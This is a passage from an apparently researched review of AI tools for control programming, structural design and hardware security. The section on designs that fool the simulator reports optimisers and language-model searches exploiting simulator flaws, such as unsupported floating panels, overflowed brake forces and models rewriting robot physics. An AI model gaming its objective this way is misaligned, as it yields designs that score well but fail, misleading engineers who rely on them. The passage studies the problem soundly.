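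The connection score covers only a small part of each diagram, typically two to five connections per section. Koziolek and colleagues left out the glue logic because engineers can write the same Boolean condition in many ways, so an exact match with the reference would be a matter of chance. This is reasonable for comparing diagrams, but it leaves the reactor interlock unscored. The alarm score shows that the model set LT-104's limits correctly at 20% and 90%, but it doesn't cover the OR and NOT functions that turn those alarms into a command to stop the acid.

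Suppose the model had used AND instead of OR:

$$\text{permit}=\neg(\text{low alarm}\land\text{high alarm}).$$

The level can't be below 20% and above 90% at once, so the permit would always be true and the interlock would never block anything. The blocks, strategy connections and alarm settings would still be correct, and the diagram would keep its perfect score.

The actual diagram was right, and Koziolek and colleagues found on inspection that the model generally turned interlocks into correct Boolean expressions, though they give no count. They also report that their simplified library made some safety features awkward to build, so the model either devised its own logic or left the feature out. Their example is a permissive range, the same kind of condition as "above 20% and below 90%".

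The test material was also easier than the material in a real project. A language model wrote all ten narratives, seven from textbook passages and three from images of piping diagrams, and engineers reviewed them before the test. Real narratives can contradict themselves, omit devices or include distorted images. The team also tried the tool on commercial projects, including a desalination plant and an asphalt plant. They report equally good output for self-contained sections with one strategy and no sequences, but publish no scores.

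All the authors work for ABB, which sells control systems and is building Spec2Control into its engineering tools. The 94–96% labour saving they report is an estimate, but they published the narratives, the diagrams and an open-source version, so others can test the claims.

Spec2Control doesn't yet handle sequences such as start-up and shutdown. The reactor needs a start-up sequence for when the level is still below 20%. Engineers usually write sequences as sequential function charts, in which each step runs until a condition allows the next to begin. *LLM4SFC* (Glick, Tchuiev et al., 2025) generated such charts for manufacturing. It gives the model a shortened notation and, while the model writes, blocks any symbol that would break the grammar. It succeeded in 75–94% of cases, but success meant only that the chart was syntactically valid, which a start-up sequence can be even if it feeds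 acid before ammonia.

### Running the 65 sections

Tu and colleagues, who work mainly for Midea and the robot maker KUKA, turned the 65 sections into projects that a computer can run. A model had to write each section in Structured Text and fit it into an existing project. The researchers then gave the same inputs to the generated program and a hidden reference program in up to six scenarios per section, some of which pushed a measurement past its limit. The score is the share of outputs whose recorded values exactly matched the reference's.

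With GPT-5.5 in SemaPLC, every project compiled, but the behaviour score was 65.4 out of 100. The average over seven models was 52.2. Unlike Spec2Control's score, the behaviour score depends on the glue logic, because a wrong Boolean expression changes the outputs.

The 98.6% and 65.4% accuracy scores aren't directly comparable because the two tests used different models and notations. Tu and colleagues also gave zero to outputs that were missing or that the test software couldn't observe, and counted harmless timing differences as errors, but they excluded alarm outputs, which matter for safety. Still, the result shows that good scores for individual connections are poor evidence of correct behaviour.

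One failure comes from an oil refinery. The narrative required a setpoint, the target value for a controller, of 500 when flow was low and 2,500 when the flow transmitter failed. If both happened, the transmitter fault had priority. Agents4PLC produced logic equivalent to this:

```
IF TransmitterFault THEN Setpoint := 2500; END_IF;
IF LowFlow THEN Setpoint := 500; END_IF;
```

Each line is correct on its own, but when both conditions hold, the second assignment overwrites the first within the same scan, and the controller receives 500. This combination is plausible because a broken transmitter may well read low.

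SemaPLC's first draft had a different mistake and used 2,500 in both cases. But SemaPLC must run the program before finishing and test it against expectations that the model derives from the narrative. It forced a low flow, got 2,500 instead of 500, and repaired the program. After any edit, SemaPLC discards all earlier test results and repeats the checks.

Tu and colleagues added the checks one at a time to measure their effect, using the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Generation alone scored 23.1 for behaviour. Adding a review against the narrative raised the score to 30.3, compilation raised it to 43.7, and test runs raised it to 54.1. Compilation helped partly because it got more programs to run. SemaPLC's advantage over Agents4PLC was smaller with a stronger model. DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 54.1 in SemaPLC and 28.3 in Agents4PLC, while GPT-5.5 scored 65.4 and 63.6.

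### Programs that control a simulated plant

SemaPLC's test supplies the inputs in advance, so the program's outputs don't affect later sensor readings as they would in a real plant. In *PLCWorld*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) built a closed-loop simulation of industrial devices and the workpieces they handle. The benchmark has 100 tasks, each run under several permitted conditions, such as a fast or slow gripper, for a total of 473 cases.

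Easy tasks involve one basic function, such as gripping a part. Medium tasks coordinate several functions within one job. Hard tasks involve independent jobs that share equipment. They are also much larger, averaging 58 or 128 signals, depending on the type of task, compared with eight or nine for easy tasks. It is therefore unclear how much of their difficulty comes from sharing equipment and how much from size.

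Six models each wrote three programs per task. A case counts as a success if the plant reaches the required state in time, with every required event in the right order. Kim and colleagues record safety violations separately, for example a forbidden movement or two conflicting commands. The percentages below pool both types of task, motion control and material handling:

| Model | Easy | Medium | Hard | Runs with a safety violation | Execution gap |
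|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 84.0 | 84.1 | 24.5 | 16.6 | 37.3 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 97.5 | 82.6 | 13.7 | 14.9 | 30.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 79.9 | 68.7 | 19.2 | 21.1 | 33.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 81.1 | 71.7 | 3.1 | 26.3 | 49.5 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 74.5 | 50.8 | 1.2 | 27.1 | 46.9 |
| GPT-4o | 8.8 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 26.5 | 87.7 |

Safety violations rose steeply with difficulty, which the overall rates don't show. GPT-5.5 broke a safety rule in under 2% of easy runs, but in 65.1% of hard motion-control runs and 32.2% of hard material-handling runs. In 16 cases, its program completed the task but broke a safety rule on the way.

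The execution gap measures how often a program that passed an earlier check goes wrong in the plant. Let $A$ be the cases whose program passed the check, $F$ the cases that failed the task and $V$ those with a safety violation. Then

$$\text{execution gap}=\frac{|A\cap(F\cup V)|}{|A|}.$$

For GPT-5.5, 1,393 of 1,419 cases passed the check. Of these, 289 failed the task, 16 broke a safety rule and 215 did both, so the gap is $520/1{,}393=37.3\%$. The check only parses the program and confirms that it has the required structure and uses the right inputs and outputs. A low gap can also make a model look better than it is if its weaker programs fail the check and so are not counted. Gemini 3.8 Flash has the smallest gap, but only 82% of its cases passed the check, compared with 98% for GPT-5.5.

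### A lift and a misread sensor

In one PLCWorld example, a gripper must hold a workpiece before a lift raises it. The generated program closes the gripper, waits for a fixed time and starts the lift. In the benchmark's basic gripping task, the gripper takes between 0.10 and 0.20 seconds to secure the part, and a scan lasts 10 milliseconds. If the program waits 0.15 seconds, the lift starts at scan 15. This is safe when the gripper takes 0.12 seconds, because it holds the part by scan 12. When the gripper takes 0.20 seconds, the part isn't secure until scan 20, so the lift rises without it.

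The commands are in the right order, and the program would pass a test with a fast gripper. The mistake is treating a command as a completed action. An engineer would normally make the lift wait until a sensor confirms the grip, and add an alarm in case the confirmation never comes.

The other failure is harder to detect. A gripper has to release a part onto a receiver. According to the task description, the sensor signal X22 confirms that the receiver has the part. The program that GPT-5.5 wrote inside Agents4PLC instead used X22 as a signal that the receiver was ready, and kept the gripper closed until X22 was true. X22 can become true only after the gripper opens, so the gripper stayed closed for all 1,600 scans under each of the three test conditions. The equivalent in the reactor would be a program that opens the acid valve only after the flow meter has detected acid.

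Agents4PLC had also generated formal properties from the task description, and a model checker confirmed that the program satisfied them. But those properties contained the same misreading, making X22 a condition for opening the gripper. The check also had no model of the plant and let X22 take any value at any time, so it did not reveal that X22 would stay false forever. This is a common-mode error, because the same wrong assumption made the program fail and kept the check from catching the failure. Agents4PLC derives its properties without seeing the code, but the same language model interprets the description both times.

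Kim and colleagues don't say how common such circular waits are. In 2,429 of the 3,331 runs that went wrong (nearly 73%), the program failed to complete its task validly by the deadline. When the researchers doubled the final deadline, only 45 of those 2,429 runs succeeded.

### Whether the extra checks helped

Kim and colleagues ran GPT-5.5 in four generate-and-verify workflows as well, with these overall success rates:

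| Method with GPT-5.5 | Success | Execution gap |
|---|---|---|
| One direct attempt | 61.1% | 39.2% |
| AutoPLC | 63.0% | 40.7% |
| LLM4PLC | 57.9% | 44.4% |
| SemaPLC | 55.4% | 45.5% |
| Agents4PLC | 52.9% | 48.8% |

None of the workflows differed in success from the direct attempt by more than the statistical uncertainty. One reason may be that none could run its program on the simulated plant. They checked grammar, compilation, generated properties or outputs under chosen inputs, and a program whose lift leaves the part behind can pass all of these checks.

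The comparison is not entirely fair to the workflows, because Kim and colleagues had to adapt them. They removed the human guidance from LLM4PLC and rebuilt Agents4PLC from its published description. The formal check timed out on 69 of the 100 Agents4PLC tasks.

The six models in the main test were at an even greater disadvantage, with one attempt per program and no tools to compile or test their code. Engineers don't work that way, and current agents wouldn't either. Newer models are also available, including GPT-6 Astra, which redesigned the stent. An agent with a recent model and access to the simulator could see the lift leave without the part and fix the program, so 24.5% is probably well below what is now possible on the hard tasks.

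PLCWorld also can't show whether engineers would do better, because nobody timed engineers on the same tasks. Four practitioners reviewed the task descriptions, which led to 18 revisions. The benchmark's reference programs succeed in all 473 cases without a violation, so the tasks are solvable, but those programs had to pass before the benchmark went into use. An engineer's first draft might also fail many of the hard cases. The tasks don't include a chemical process, and Kim and colleagues have not compared the simulated devices with measurements from real ones.

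### Recovering a program from its records

*Trace2ST* (Chang and Khan, November 2026) shows how much a model can gain from testing its own program. Old plants sometimes lose their controllers' source code but keep years of recorded inputs and outputs. Chang and Khan asked Claude agents to reconstruct 47 programs from such records alone. Each agent wrote a program from a summary of 4,000 scans. It could then request up to three checks, in which software replayed the recorded inputs through the program and returned examples of any mismatches.

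The agents reproduced the record exactly for 43 of the 47 programs. On new random inputs, the reconstructed programs agreed with the originals on 94% of scans. Agreement fell to 83% on inputs that Chang and Khan had designed to trigger rare behaviour, such as a reset after a fault. For a pulse generator that had matched its record perfectly, agreement fell to 13%.

Most of the errors were in parts of the program that the record had never exercised. For 31 imperfect programs, the researchers gave fresh agents a second record that included rare events. Agreement on other unusual inputs rose from 80% to 98%. A classical method that builds a state machine from the records improved only from 34% to 44%. This method cannot represent elapsed time directly, so it represents a three-second timer as 30 states, whereas a language model writes a timer.

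For 30 of the programs, the original authors had also stated a total of 275 rules, mostly about safety. The original programs satisfied 273 of them, and the agents' second versions satisfied 271. This is encouraging, but the agents were copying behaviour that someone else had already designed, so the result doesn't compare how well AI and engineers design control programs.

In a well-run plant, the reactor's level may stay between 20% and 90% for years, so a reconstructed program with no interlock would match every scan in the archive. To recover the interlock rule, an engineer would have to connect the old controller to simulated sensors and feed it a level of 95%.

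## Generating physical structures

Engineers also have to design the reactor vessel and the steel that supports it. For decades, they have used software to search for good shapes. A language model can now set up the search, run it and deal with many of its failures.

A numerical optimiser for structures relies on a physics solver, a program that computes how each candidate shape behaves. Suppose the reactor stands on tubular steel legs, and the only number to choose is their wall thickness $t$ in millimetres. The objective is to use as little steel as possible. The limit is a unity check, the computed stress divided by the highest stress that the design code allows, which must not exceed 1. If the solver gives 0.92 for a 10 mm wall, and stress is inversely proportional to thickness, then

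$$\text{UC}(t)=0.92\times\frac{10}{t}\le 1\quad\Longrightarrow\quad t\ge 9.2.$$

The software might try 9 mm, get 1.02, reject it and work back up to 9.2 mm. The legs are now 8% lighter because the search has used up the margin that the engineer had left, but the layout is no better.

Real structures have many more dimensions and limits, so the software repeats this cycle of proposing, computing and revising many times.

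### Topology optimisation

Topology optimisation determines where a structure should have material. An engineer specifies a block of space, the points where the structure must connect to something else, and the loads it must carry. Software then divides the block into small elements and makes each one either solid or empty.

Yu and colleagues, whose agent designed the floating wind foundation, write the problem as

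$$\begin{aligned}\text{minimise}\quad & C=\tfrac12\,\mathbf U^{\mathsf T}\mathbf K\,\mathbf U\\ \text{subject to}\quad & \sum_{e=1}^{N}V_e\,\rho_e=m_{\text{goal}}V_0,\qquad \rho_e\in\{0.001,\,1\}.\end{aligned}$$

The software may fill only a fixed share of the block with steel, and it looks for the arrangement that deforms least under the load. $C$ is the compliance, the energy stored in the structure as it deforms. $\mathbf U$ lists how far each point moves, and $\mathbf K$ describes the stiffness of the whole structure. Element $e$ has volume $V_e$, and its density $\rho_e$ is 1 if it is steel. Empty elements get 0.001 rather than zero because elements with no stiffness can make the equations unsolvable. $V_0$ is the volume of the block, and $m_{\text{goal}}$ is the share of it to fill with steel.

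Nobody can try every arrangement, since even 1,000 elements allow about $10^{301}$ arrangements. Yu and colleagues instead used bi-directional evolutionary structural optimisation, which ranks elements by the strain energy each one stores per unit of volume. The method removes steel where this energy density is low, puts steel back where it is high, and runs the solver again until compliance changes by less than 0.1% between rounds.

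A small example shows why the ranking works. Three struts, each containing the same volume of steel, support a reactor that presses down with 120 kilonewtons. Two are upright, with stiffnesses of 60 and 50 kilonewtons per millimetre. The third is slanted and adds only 10 kilonewtons per millimetre of vertical stiffness. The reactor sinks by 1 millimetre, so the compliance is 60 joules, of which the struts store 30, 25 and 5 joules respectively.

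| Strut removed | Reactor sinks by | Compliance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 mm | 60 J |
| Slanted | 1.09 mm | 65 J |
| Stiffest upright | 2.00 mm | 120 J |

The software would remove the slanted strut, which is correct for the problem as stated, but that strut may be the only one that resists a sideways push from wind or an earthquake. The software would have kept it if the engineer had entered a sideways load. An omission in the specification therefore leads directly to missing steel in a structure that looks efficient.

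### A foundation for a 20-megawatt turbine

The wind study uses topology optimisation as one step in a longer process. The language model first turns the owner's wishes, the sea conditions at the site and the classification rules into a structured specification. The agent then takes its starting dimensions and layout from an existing reference platform and runs the topology optimiser on them.

Next it enlarges the result. Vertical dimensions stay the same, while horizontal ones grow by a factor that starts at

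$$s_0=\sqrt{P_{\text{target}}/P_{\text{base}}}.$$

Scaling a 5-megawatt reference platform to 20 megawatts gives an initial scale factor of $s_0=\sqrt{20/5}=2$, so the columns stand twice as far apart. A further calculation adjusts this factor to minimize steel per megawatt while keeping the platform's tilt to at most 5° under the turbine's rated thrust.

Particle swarm optimisation then sets the diameters and wall thicknesses. It moves a group of candidate designs through the range of possible dimensions, steering each towards the best design it has reached itself and the best that any of the group has reached. The search runs for up to 100 generations and minimises weight subject to these limits:

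- The platform's tilt in operation averages no more than 5° and never exceeds 10°.
- Every strength unity check is at most 1.
- The structure's natural frequency stays clear of the rhythms of the turning rotor and its passing blades, which could otherwise make it resonate.
- Fatigue damage at critical welds stays within its allowance.

The swarm uses quick estimates of stress and deflection. Zwind, a program that simulates wind, waves, moorings and turbine control together, evaluates the design more fully.

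The language model mostly decides what to run next. The agent rebuilds part of the mesh if it is distorted, shortens the time step if a simulation becomes unstable, and changes the dimensions or returns to an earlier stage if a design breaks a limit. These corrections come from a predefined list, and each tool accepts only inputs in a fixed format. Engineers normally do this work by hand, and Yu and colleagues argue convincingly that moving data between programs and recovering from failures takes up much of a design team's time.

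The resulting foundation uses 255.5 tonnes of steel per megawatt, compared with 278 for TuQiang, which more than 200 people designed. At 20 megawatts, that is 5,110 tonnes instead of 5,560. In simulated extreme seas, the generated platform moves about as much as TuQiang does, or less.

The capital cost also falls by 8.1%, from ¥19,800 to ¥18,197 per kilowatt, but this looks like the same finding twice. TuQiang's cost multiplied by the ratio of the two steel figures is

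$$19{,}800\times\frac{255.5}{278}=18{,}197,$$

which matches the reported cost to the yuan. If Yu and colleagues did scale the cost this way, they assumed that everything else in it becomes cheaper in proportion to the steel.

Both designs pass their unity checks, but the comparison doesn't hold their remaining margins equal. Some of the 8.1% difference in steel could therefore come from using up margin rather than from a better layout, as with the reactor's legs.

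TuQiang's chief scientist helped to conceive the study, and the chief engineer of its foundation supplied the design data. Neither has much reason to make TuQiang look bad, so the figures for TuQiang are probably reliable. But the team is applying for patents on the new work.

### The pass mark of 85

The agent needs a rule for when to stop. An "Automated Reviewer" gives each candidate five scores from 0 to 100 and combines them:

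$$S=0.15\,s_{\text{capacity}}+0.30\,s_{\text{steel}}+0.25\,s_{\text{cost}}+0.15\,s_{\text{construction}}+0.15\,s_{\text{fatigue}}.$$

A candidate passes if $S$ is at least 85 and no single score is below 60. Suppose a design has the minimum score for fatigue and 95 for everything else. Then

$$S=0.85\times95+0.15\times60=80.75+9=89.75,$$

which is comfortably above the pass mark. Strength in four areas can thus make up for a poor result in fatigue, the gradual cracking of steel under repeated loads.

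The structural limits reduce this danger because they apply separately from the total score. The study uses a fatigue factor of 3, so computed damage over the 25-year design life may reach at most a third of the level at which failure is expected. A design that exceeds this limit does not pass, even if its total score is 100.

Because the limits are handled separately, the score mainly measures economy. Steel and cost make up 55% of the weight, and if cost follows steel, they are nearly one criterion. Capacity makes up another 15% and is scored on a scale based on existing projects of 2 to 20 megawatts, so any design for a 20-megawatt turbine probably scores well on it.

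Yu and colleagues nevertheless call the threshold "a faithful predictor of professional regulatory judgment". Their main evidence is that the China Classification Society gave approval in principle to the best candidate, which scored 91. One approval can't establish this, because even if only half of designs scoring above 85 were good enough, a single submission would still succeed half the time. No candidate that scored below 85 went to the society, so nobody knows whether it would have rejected one.

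The way the team chose 85 counts against the claim. That number is the 90th percentile of the reference projects that had already passed regulatory review, so about nine in ten of those approved designs would fail the agent's test. A demanding target is useful when the aim is to beat existing designs, but it doesn't separate designs a certifier would approve from those they would reject.

The team also scored the reference projects a second time, using published classification rules. The two sets of scores had a rank correlation of 0.717, where 1 would mean the same order, and differed by 3.9 points on average. For 89% of projects, both scores were at least 60 and within 15 points of each other. This is a generous definition of agreement, since a B grade spans 15 points. The team produced both sets of scores, and the reference projects offer little evidence about designs that deserve rejection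 because they are all real projects.

A proper test would send the society perhaps 20 candidates with scores from 60 to 95, without revealing the scores, and compare its decisions with the agent's. That would be expensive, which is why the team built an automated reviewer.

### From an approved concept to steel

The society's experts asked three rounds of questions, first about the overall rationale and stability, then about strength and fatigue, and finally about the moorings and behaviour in extreme conditions. The agent's five scores do not include stability or moorings, which is another reason to distinguish the score from the approval.

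The team answered with further analyses and revised the design before the society issued its certificate. The agent's records helped the team trace each question to the calculation behind it. Yu and colleagues don't say how many of the revisions the agent made, so the approved foundation is best described as the joint work of an agent, its developers and a review panel.

People carry out all the detailed design and construction that follow approval in principle, as well as later inspections and approvals. The agent doesn't produce weld maps, inspection schedules or plans for lifting sections in the shipyard, and it takes fabrication limits from approximate descriptions in its prompt. Zwind can't fully resolve breaking waves slamming into a column, so engineers still need wave basin tests, which the agent can't arrange.

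Set-up took about three person-months, which is small compared with the effort behind TuQiang, but that effort included work the agent did not do. The main figures come from single runs, and a language model can make different decisions each time. Yu and colleagues recommend repeated runs for regulatory submissions. They also acknowledge that the agent's other viable candidates had weaker trade-offs.

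A much smaller structure raises the same manufacturing problem. In *Exploring generative design AI tools for astronomical instrumentation*, Chahid, Aretos and colleagues (2026) used Autodesk's commercial software to redesign the chassis of a small satellite that carries a folding telescope. They specified the connection points, the space the telescope needs, the loads, a mass below 1.5 kg and a lowest natural frequency of at least 100 hertz. In under two hours, the software produced more than 80 designs for 3D printing, milling or casting.

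Every design met the frequency limit, but the printed design that Chahid and colleagues examined exceeded the maximum overhang of 45°, one of the manufacturing limits. Steeper overhangs need temporary supports during printing. The researchers attribute the problem to the positions of the connection points and the reserved space, which left the software too little room. They found the results far from ready for manufacture. An engineer still has to choose a design, considering lead time and available machines, then add features such as holes and repeat the stress analysis.

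Chahid and colleagues conclude that the tool is most useful for brainstorming, and that its long set-up makes it worthwhile only for valuable parts. They started from a conventional chassis but do not compare its mass or stiffness with that of the generated one. Generating 80 concepts in two hours is impressive, but that time excludes the set-up and the work that follows.

### Designs that fool the simulator

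An optimiser improves whatever number the simulator computes. If the simulator is wrong about some unusual shape, that shape may get the highest score.

In 1997, Feldt used an evolutionary algorithm to design a brake for aircraft landing on a carrier. The aircraft catches a cable, and the system presses on two drums to slow it down. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of such cases, reports that the algorithm found seemingly near-perfect designs almost at once, even for heavy bombers. These designs created forces too large for the computer to store, so the stored number rolled over to zero and the simulation rated the braking as perfectly gentle. A real brake of that kind could have torn the aircraft apart.

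*Optimized Three-Dimensional Photovoltaic Structures with LLM guided Tree Search* (Brenner, Dorfman and Platt, 2026) used a language model to write and rewrite programs that arrange solar panels in three dimensions above a roof. At six-minute intervals through a June day in Boston, a simulator traced rays from points on each panel towards the sun to check whether another panel was in the way, then added up the energy.

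The first search found a structure about four times as productive as a flat panel, but some of its panels hung unsupported in mid-air, and light passed underneath. A coding agent identified the problem and added a check that starts from the panels on the ground, follows shared corners from panel to panel, and penalises the design if it can't reach every panel.

The next search produced slivers less than a millimetre wide and stacks of overlapping panels. The gaps between them were too small for the simulator's numerical precision, so it let light pass through solid panels and counted the same sunlight on several layers. Brenner and colleagues patched this too. A human expert worked with the coding agent to decide which results were physically impossible.

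| Design after the patches | Limit on panel area (flat panel = 1) | Energy in one day (mWh) |
|---|---|---|
| Flat panel | 1 | 1,012.3 |
| Open cube, designed by people in 2012 | 5 | 2,265.3 |
| Best generated design | 5 | 2,330.5 |
| Best generated design | 20 | 2,314.1 |

In the corrected simulator, the generated design beat the human one by 2.9% with the same area of panels. This gain is tiny compared with what the first search seemed to offer. The last row also shows that the search can miss good designs. A looser limit can't make the best possible design worse, because the smaller structure would still be allowed.

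Each patch fixes only a flaw that somebody has already found. Two panels that share one corner now count as connected. Such a joint might not survive a gust of wind, but the simulator computes only light and does not test strength. The objective also differs from what a homeowner would want, because the score covers only 21 June. The design in the last row therefore tilts some panels by exactly 19° to suit the height of the midday sun on that day.

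*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 cases of surprising behaviour across machine learning, 16 of them newly recounted by the scientists involved. It concludes that modern foundation models haven't solved the problem of exploited loopholes and can make it worse. The cases show that the problem extends well beyond solar panels, although a collection of striking examples can't show how often it happens.

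A similar problem, harder to spot than floating panels, could affect the wind foundation or the reactor's legs. Suppose a solver's stress figures are wrong by up to 5% in either direction. Among thousands of lightweight candidates near the stress limit, those that pass tend to be the ones whose stress the solver underestimates, and the lightest survivor is likely to be one of them. An engineer who compares five designs faces the same bias, but much less of it, so a second solver or a physical test is more valuable after a large search than after a small one.

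*ArtifactArena* (Tiwary, Mayo and colleagues, 2026) asked 21 language models to design the bodies and control programs of simulated robots that push each other off a raised ring. Before each contest, software deletes any collision settings or gravity compensation that a model has written into its robot, so that the robot can't win by changing the physics.

GPT-6 Astra ranked first with a rating of 1,539, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 at 1,310. On the usual scale for such ratings, that lead means winning about 79% of matches between the two. For 15 of the 21 models, the best robot came from a process in which fixed software tested each version and returned the results. Models that could devise their own tests generally did worse, partly because those tests sometimes didn't match what won tournaments. Tiwary and colleagues state that the ranking measures design in simulation rather than real-world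 ability. The ranking also doesn't compare the models with engineers.

### DARPA's Symbiotic Design programme

DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, tried to combine this kind of search with human judgement. Its Symbiotic Design for Cyber Physical Systems programme, now complete, aimed to cut the time from conception to deployment from years to months. DARPA argued that engineers with limited time stick to familiar designs and miss better, unconventional ones. AI "co-designers" would search more widely, while people contributed intuition across different fields.

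When the programme launched in 2019, officials expected design to become about ten times as productive. They also wanted systems to be harder to attack, according to Defense One's *DARPA Wants AI to Help Make Weapons More Hacker-Proof*. DARPA's summary of the completed programme gives no results, so the evidence comes from the teams that took part.

A team at Vanderbilt University built a "Design Oracle", which took a set of connected components from an automated designer and evaluated the whole vehicle. Vardhan reports in *DARPA SDCPS* that work there on underwater vehicles, using CAD and flow-simulation software, reduced drag by 46%, but does not state the original hull's drag. Vardhan also trained surrogate models, which learn to predict a simulator's output without running it. They were about 100 times faster than the simulator, with an average error of 1.85%.

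For a DARPA challenge, a University of Pennsylvania team searched for drone designs that could complete set missions, representing each drone as a network of batteries, motors, propellers and wings. One search adjusted everything at once, another separated the choice of parts from their dimensions, and a third built new layouts piece by piece. xLab's *Symbiotic Design for Cyber Physical Systems* shows that the best design that started from a standard four-rotor drone had one propeller smaller than the others, which few engineers would choose. The team scored its designs only in a flight simulation, so it is impossible to tell whether the smaller propeller is clever or merely suits the simulator.

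In the drone work, evaluating 100,000 designs would have taken 277.7 days of computing, or about four minutes each. The surrogate model described in *Design of Unmanned Air Vehicles Using Transformer Surrogate Models* (2022) reduced this to 60.6 days by removing poor designs early. The research institute SRI led the creation of AircraftVerse, a public collection of roughly 28,000 AI-generated drone designs.

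The DARPA-funded tool *AGENT* (2025) trained a language model on that collection. The model can both generate a drone and predict how the simulator would rate it. This lets engineers get suggestions quickly but risks common-mode error. If the model has learned something false about large propellers, for example, it may both propose them too often and rate them too highly. The original simulator could catch the mistake, but only where the simulator is right.

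The Southwest Research Institute (SwRI) built a catalogue of commercially available parts and a simulator for the programme, and later compared them with real equipment in a wind tunnel. It tested motors and propellers against their manufacturers' data, then a commercial drone, and finally a drone that it had designed from the catalogue and built. SwRI calls the agreement between test and simulation "reasonable" but gives no figures, and it doesn't say whether an algorithm or a person chose the parts for the drone it built. Nobody compared that drone in flight with one that engineers had designed for the same mission. None of these results measures resistance to attack, although that was one of the programme's original aims.

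### Hardware outside the simulator

Physical tests of generated designs remain rare. *Can It Actually Work?* (2026) tests whether agents can design working mechanisms such as clamps, coin sorters and alarm clocks, and finds that structured tests with diagnostic feedback help them succeed more often. Fair tests are hard to write because designs can work in different ways. For example, a test that starts by winding the clock would fail a working alarm clock that runs on a falling weight instead of a spring. The paper shows one printed prototype, a device for accessing cups.

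A far larger example is Aires Tide, a cone-shaped vehicle up to 11 feet long, meant to measure the heat and vibration that a nuclear weapon would experience on its way to a target. AI tools helped to design its internal structure and place sensors and power equipment, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *Aires Tide, a new concept for fast-tracked flight tests*. In SIGNAL Media's *Turning the Tide in AI Mechanical Engineering*, the project lead explained that an engineer might ask for a structure that holds the payload in a certain place without overheating. The AI would then run the simulations, compare the results and present several options.

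The laboratories designed, built and tested several vehicles between October 2025 and March 2026, a process that Sandia says would normally take about two years. In May they dropped two half-scale versions from a balloon at 32,000 feet and recovered one. NNSA, the US nuclear weapons agency that led the project, called both flights successful (NNSA, 2026).

These flights are good evidence that the team could turn a partly generated design into hardware that flies, but they were too slow to test whether the structure withstands the heat of re-entry. Even without air resistance, an object falling from 32,000 feet reaches only about 440 metres a second, whereas re-entry speeds are several kilometres a second. The vehicle is a demonstrator and not intended for production.

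The savings are also hard to attribute to AI. NNSA describes Aires Tide as 15 times cheaper and seven times faster than traditional manufacturing, although taking five months instead of two years is about five times faster. The team printed the fuselage as seven nested pieces at the same time, in less than six days, and Sandia credits this with a significant part of the savings. Engineers could have printed a structure of their own design in the same way, but the laboratories did not build one, so the flights provide no comparison between the generated structure and an engineer's.

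## How security weaknesses enter a design

A design can meet its specification and still be insecure. The requirements don't mention the missing protection, so the functional tests don't check for it.

### A circuit that keeps its secret

Suppose a chip in a controller encrypts messages. For each message, the chip loads a secret key and the plain text into registers, which hold values between steps. It then computes the encrypted text, puts it on the output and raises a "done" signal. A functional specification describes these steps, and a functional test checks that the encrypted text is correct.

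After the "done" signal, the key may still be in its register, where a later user of the same circuit could obtain it. The CWE catalogue lists this flaw as CWE-226, sensitive information that a design fails to remove before reusing a resource. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Unsaid, Unsafe?*, list three obligations that a safe circuit has to meet:

- It overwrites every register that held a secret before it signals completion.
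- It also does this after an error or an abort.
- It shows no leftover values on its outputs between completion and the next write.

None of these changes the encrypted text, so a circuit that violates all three can pass every functional test. They are implicit security obligations. Formally, a specification $s$ is incomplete with respect to a weakness $w$ if

$$\exists\,o\in O_w:\quad s\nvDash o,$$

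where $O_w$ is the set of protections that prevent the weakness, and $s\nvDash o$ means that protection $o$ does not follow from the specification. A requirement can imply a protection without mentioning security. "The buffer reads zero after completion" implies the first obligation, for example, but it doesn't clearly cover an abort.

Human designers can look up security requirements in threat models, review checklists and security configuration files. OpenTitan, an open-source project for security chips, requires designers to list each circuit block's countermeasures in a separate file. Yang and colleagues counted 283 countermeasures in these files and found none that appeared only in a functional description. The count doesn't show how many also appear in the functional descriptions. Still, an AI model that receives only the functional description has less to work from than the engineer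 had, and nobody can patch a circuit once the chip is made.

### Who may change the reactor's limits

The reactor's level interlock has the same kind of gap. Suppose the narrative adds that the high limit is adjustable and starts at 90%. A program could implement this as follows:

```
IF NewLimitRequest THEN
    HighLimit := NewLimit;
END_IF;
```

A tester requests a limit of 85%, fills the simulated reactor to 85% and sees the acid valve close. The program passes, although anyone who can set those two variables can also raise the limit to 99%. A safer version needs only a longer condition:

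```
IF NewLimitRequest AND EngineerAuthorised
   AND NewLimit >= 80.0 AND NewLimit <= 90.0 THEN
    HighLimit := NewLimit;
END_IF;
```

Both versions give the same result when an authorised engineer requests 85%. A tester can tell them apart only by making a request that should fail, such as 99%, or 85% without authorisation.

Even the longer condition protects only one way of changing the limit. *HardSecBench* (Chen, Shuai and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example from a circuit. A model designed a configuration register that was supposed to lock after one write. The normal interface enforced the lock, but a second interface, for direct memory access, never checked it. In the reactor, the operator's screen might enforce the 90% ceiling while a maintenance connection writes directly to `HighLimit`.

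A model can add a check like `EngineerAuthorised` on request, but it can't infer from the narrative who at the plant should have that authority. For example, a shift supervisor might be allowed to lower the limit but not raise it. The plant's owner has to make that decision, and a good tool would prompt the owner for it.

### Working circuits that fail security tests

Yang and colleagues built the benchmark SecRTL-Gen to measure how often models omit such protections. It contains 98 circuit designs from OpenTitan and three other open-source projects, each in four hardware description languages, making 392 tasks. The specifications describe what each circuit does but deliberately leave out how to secure it. Every task has one set of tests for function and another for security, and three engineers with industry experience reviewed each case.

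The designs cover five families of weakness: leftover secrets, poor isolation of shared resources, overlaps between protected areas of memory, hardware features that software can reach but shouldn't, and registers that users can access without the necessary privileges. The last two are closest to the reactor's problem.

Each model wrote every design five times, with these average pass rates:

| Model | Function (%) | Security (%) | Both (%) |
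|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M3 | 79.4 | 20.1 | 16.1 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 78.2 | 35.4 | 31.5 |
| GLM-5.2 | 76.2 | 17.6 | 14.2 |
| Mimo-v2.5-Pro | 74.2 | 28.7 | 24.8 |
| DeepSeek-v4-Pro | 73.4 | 14.5 | 8.4 |

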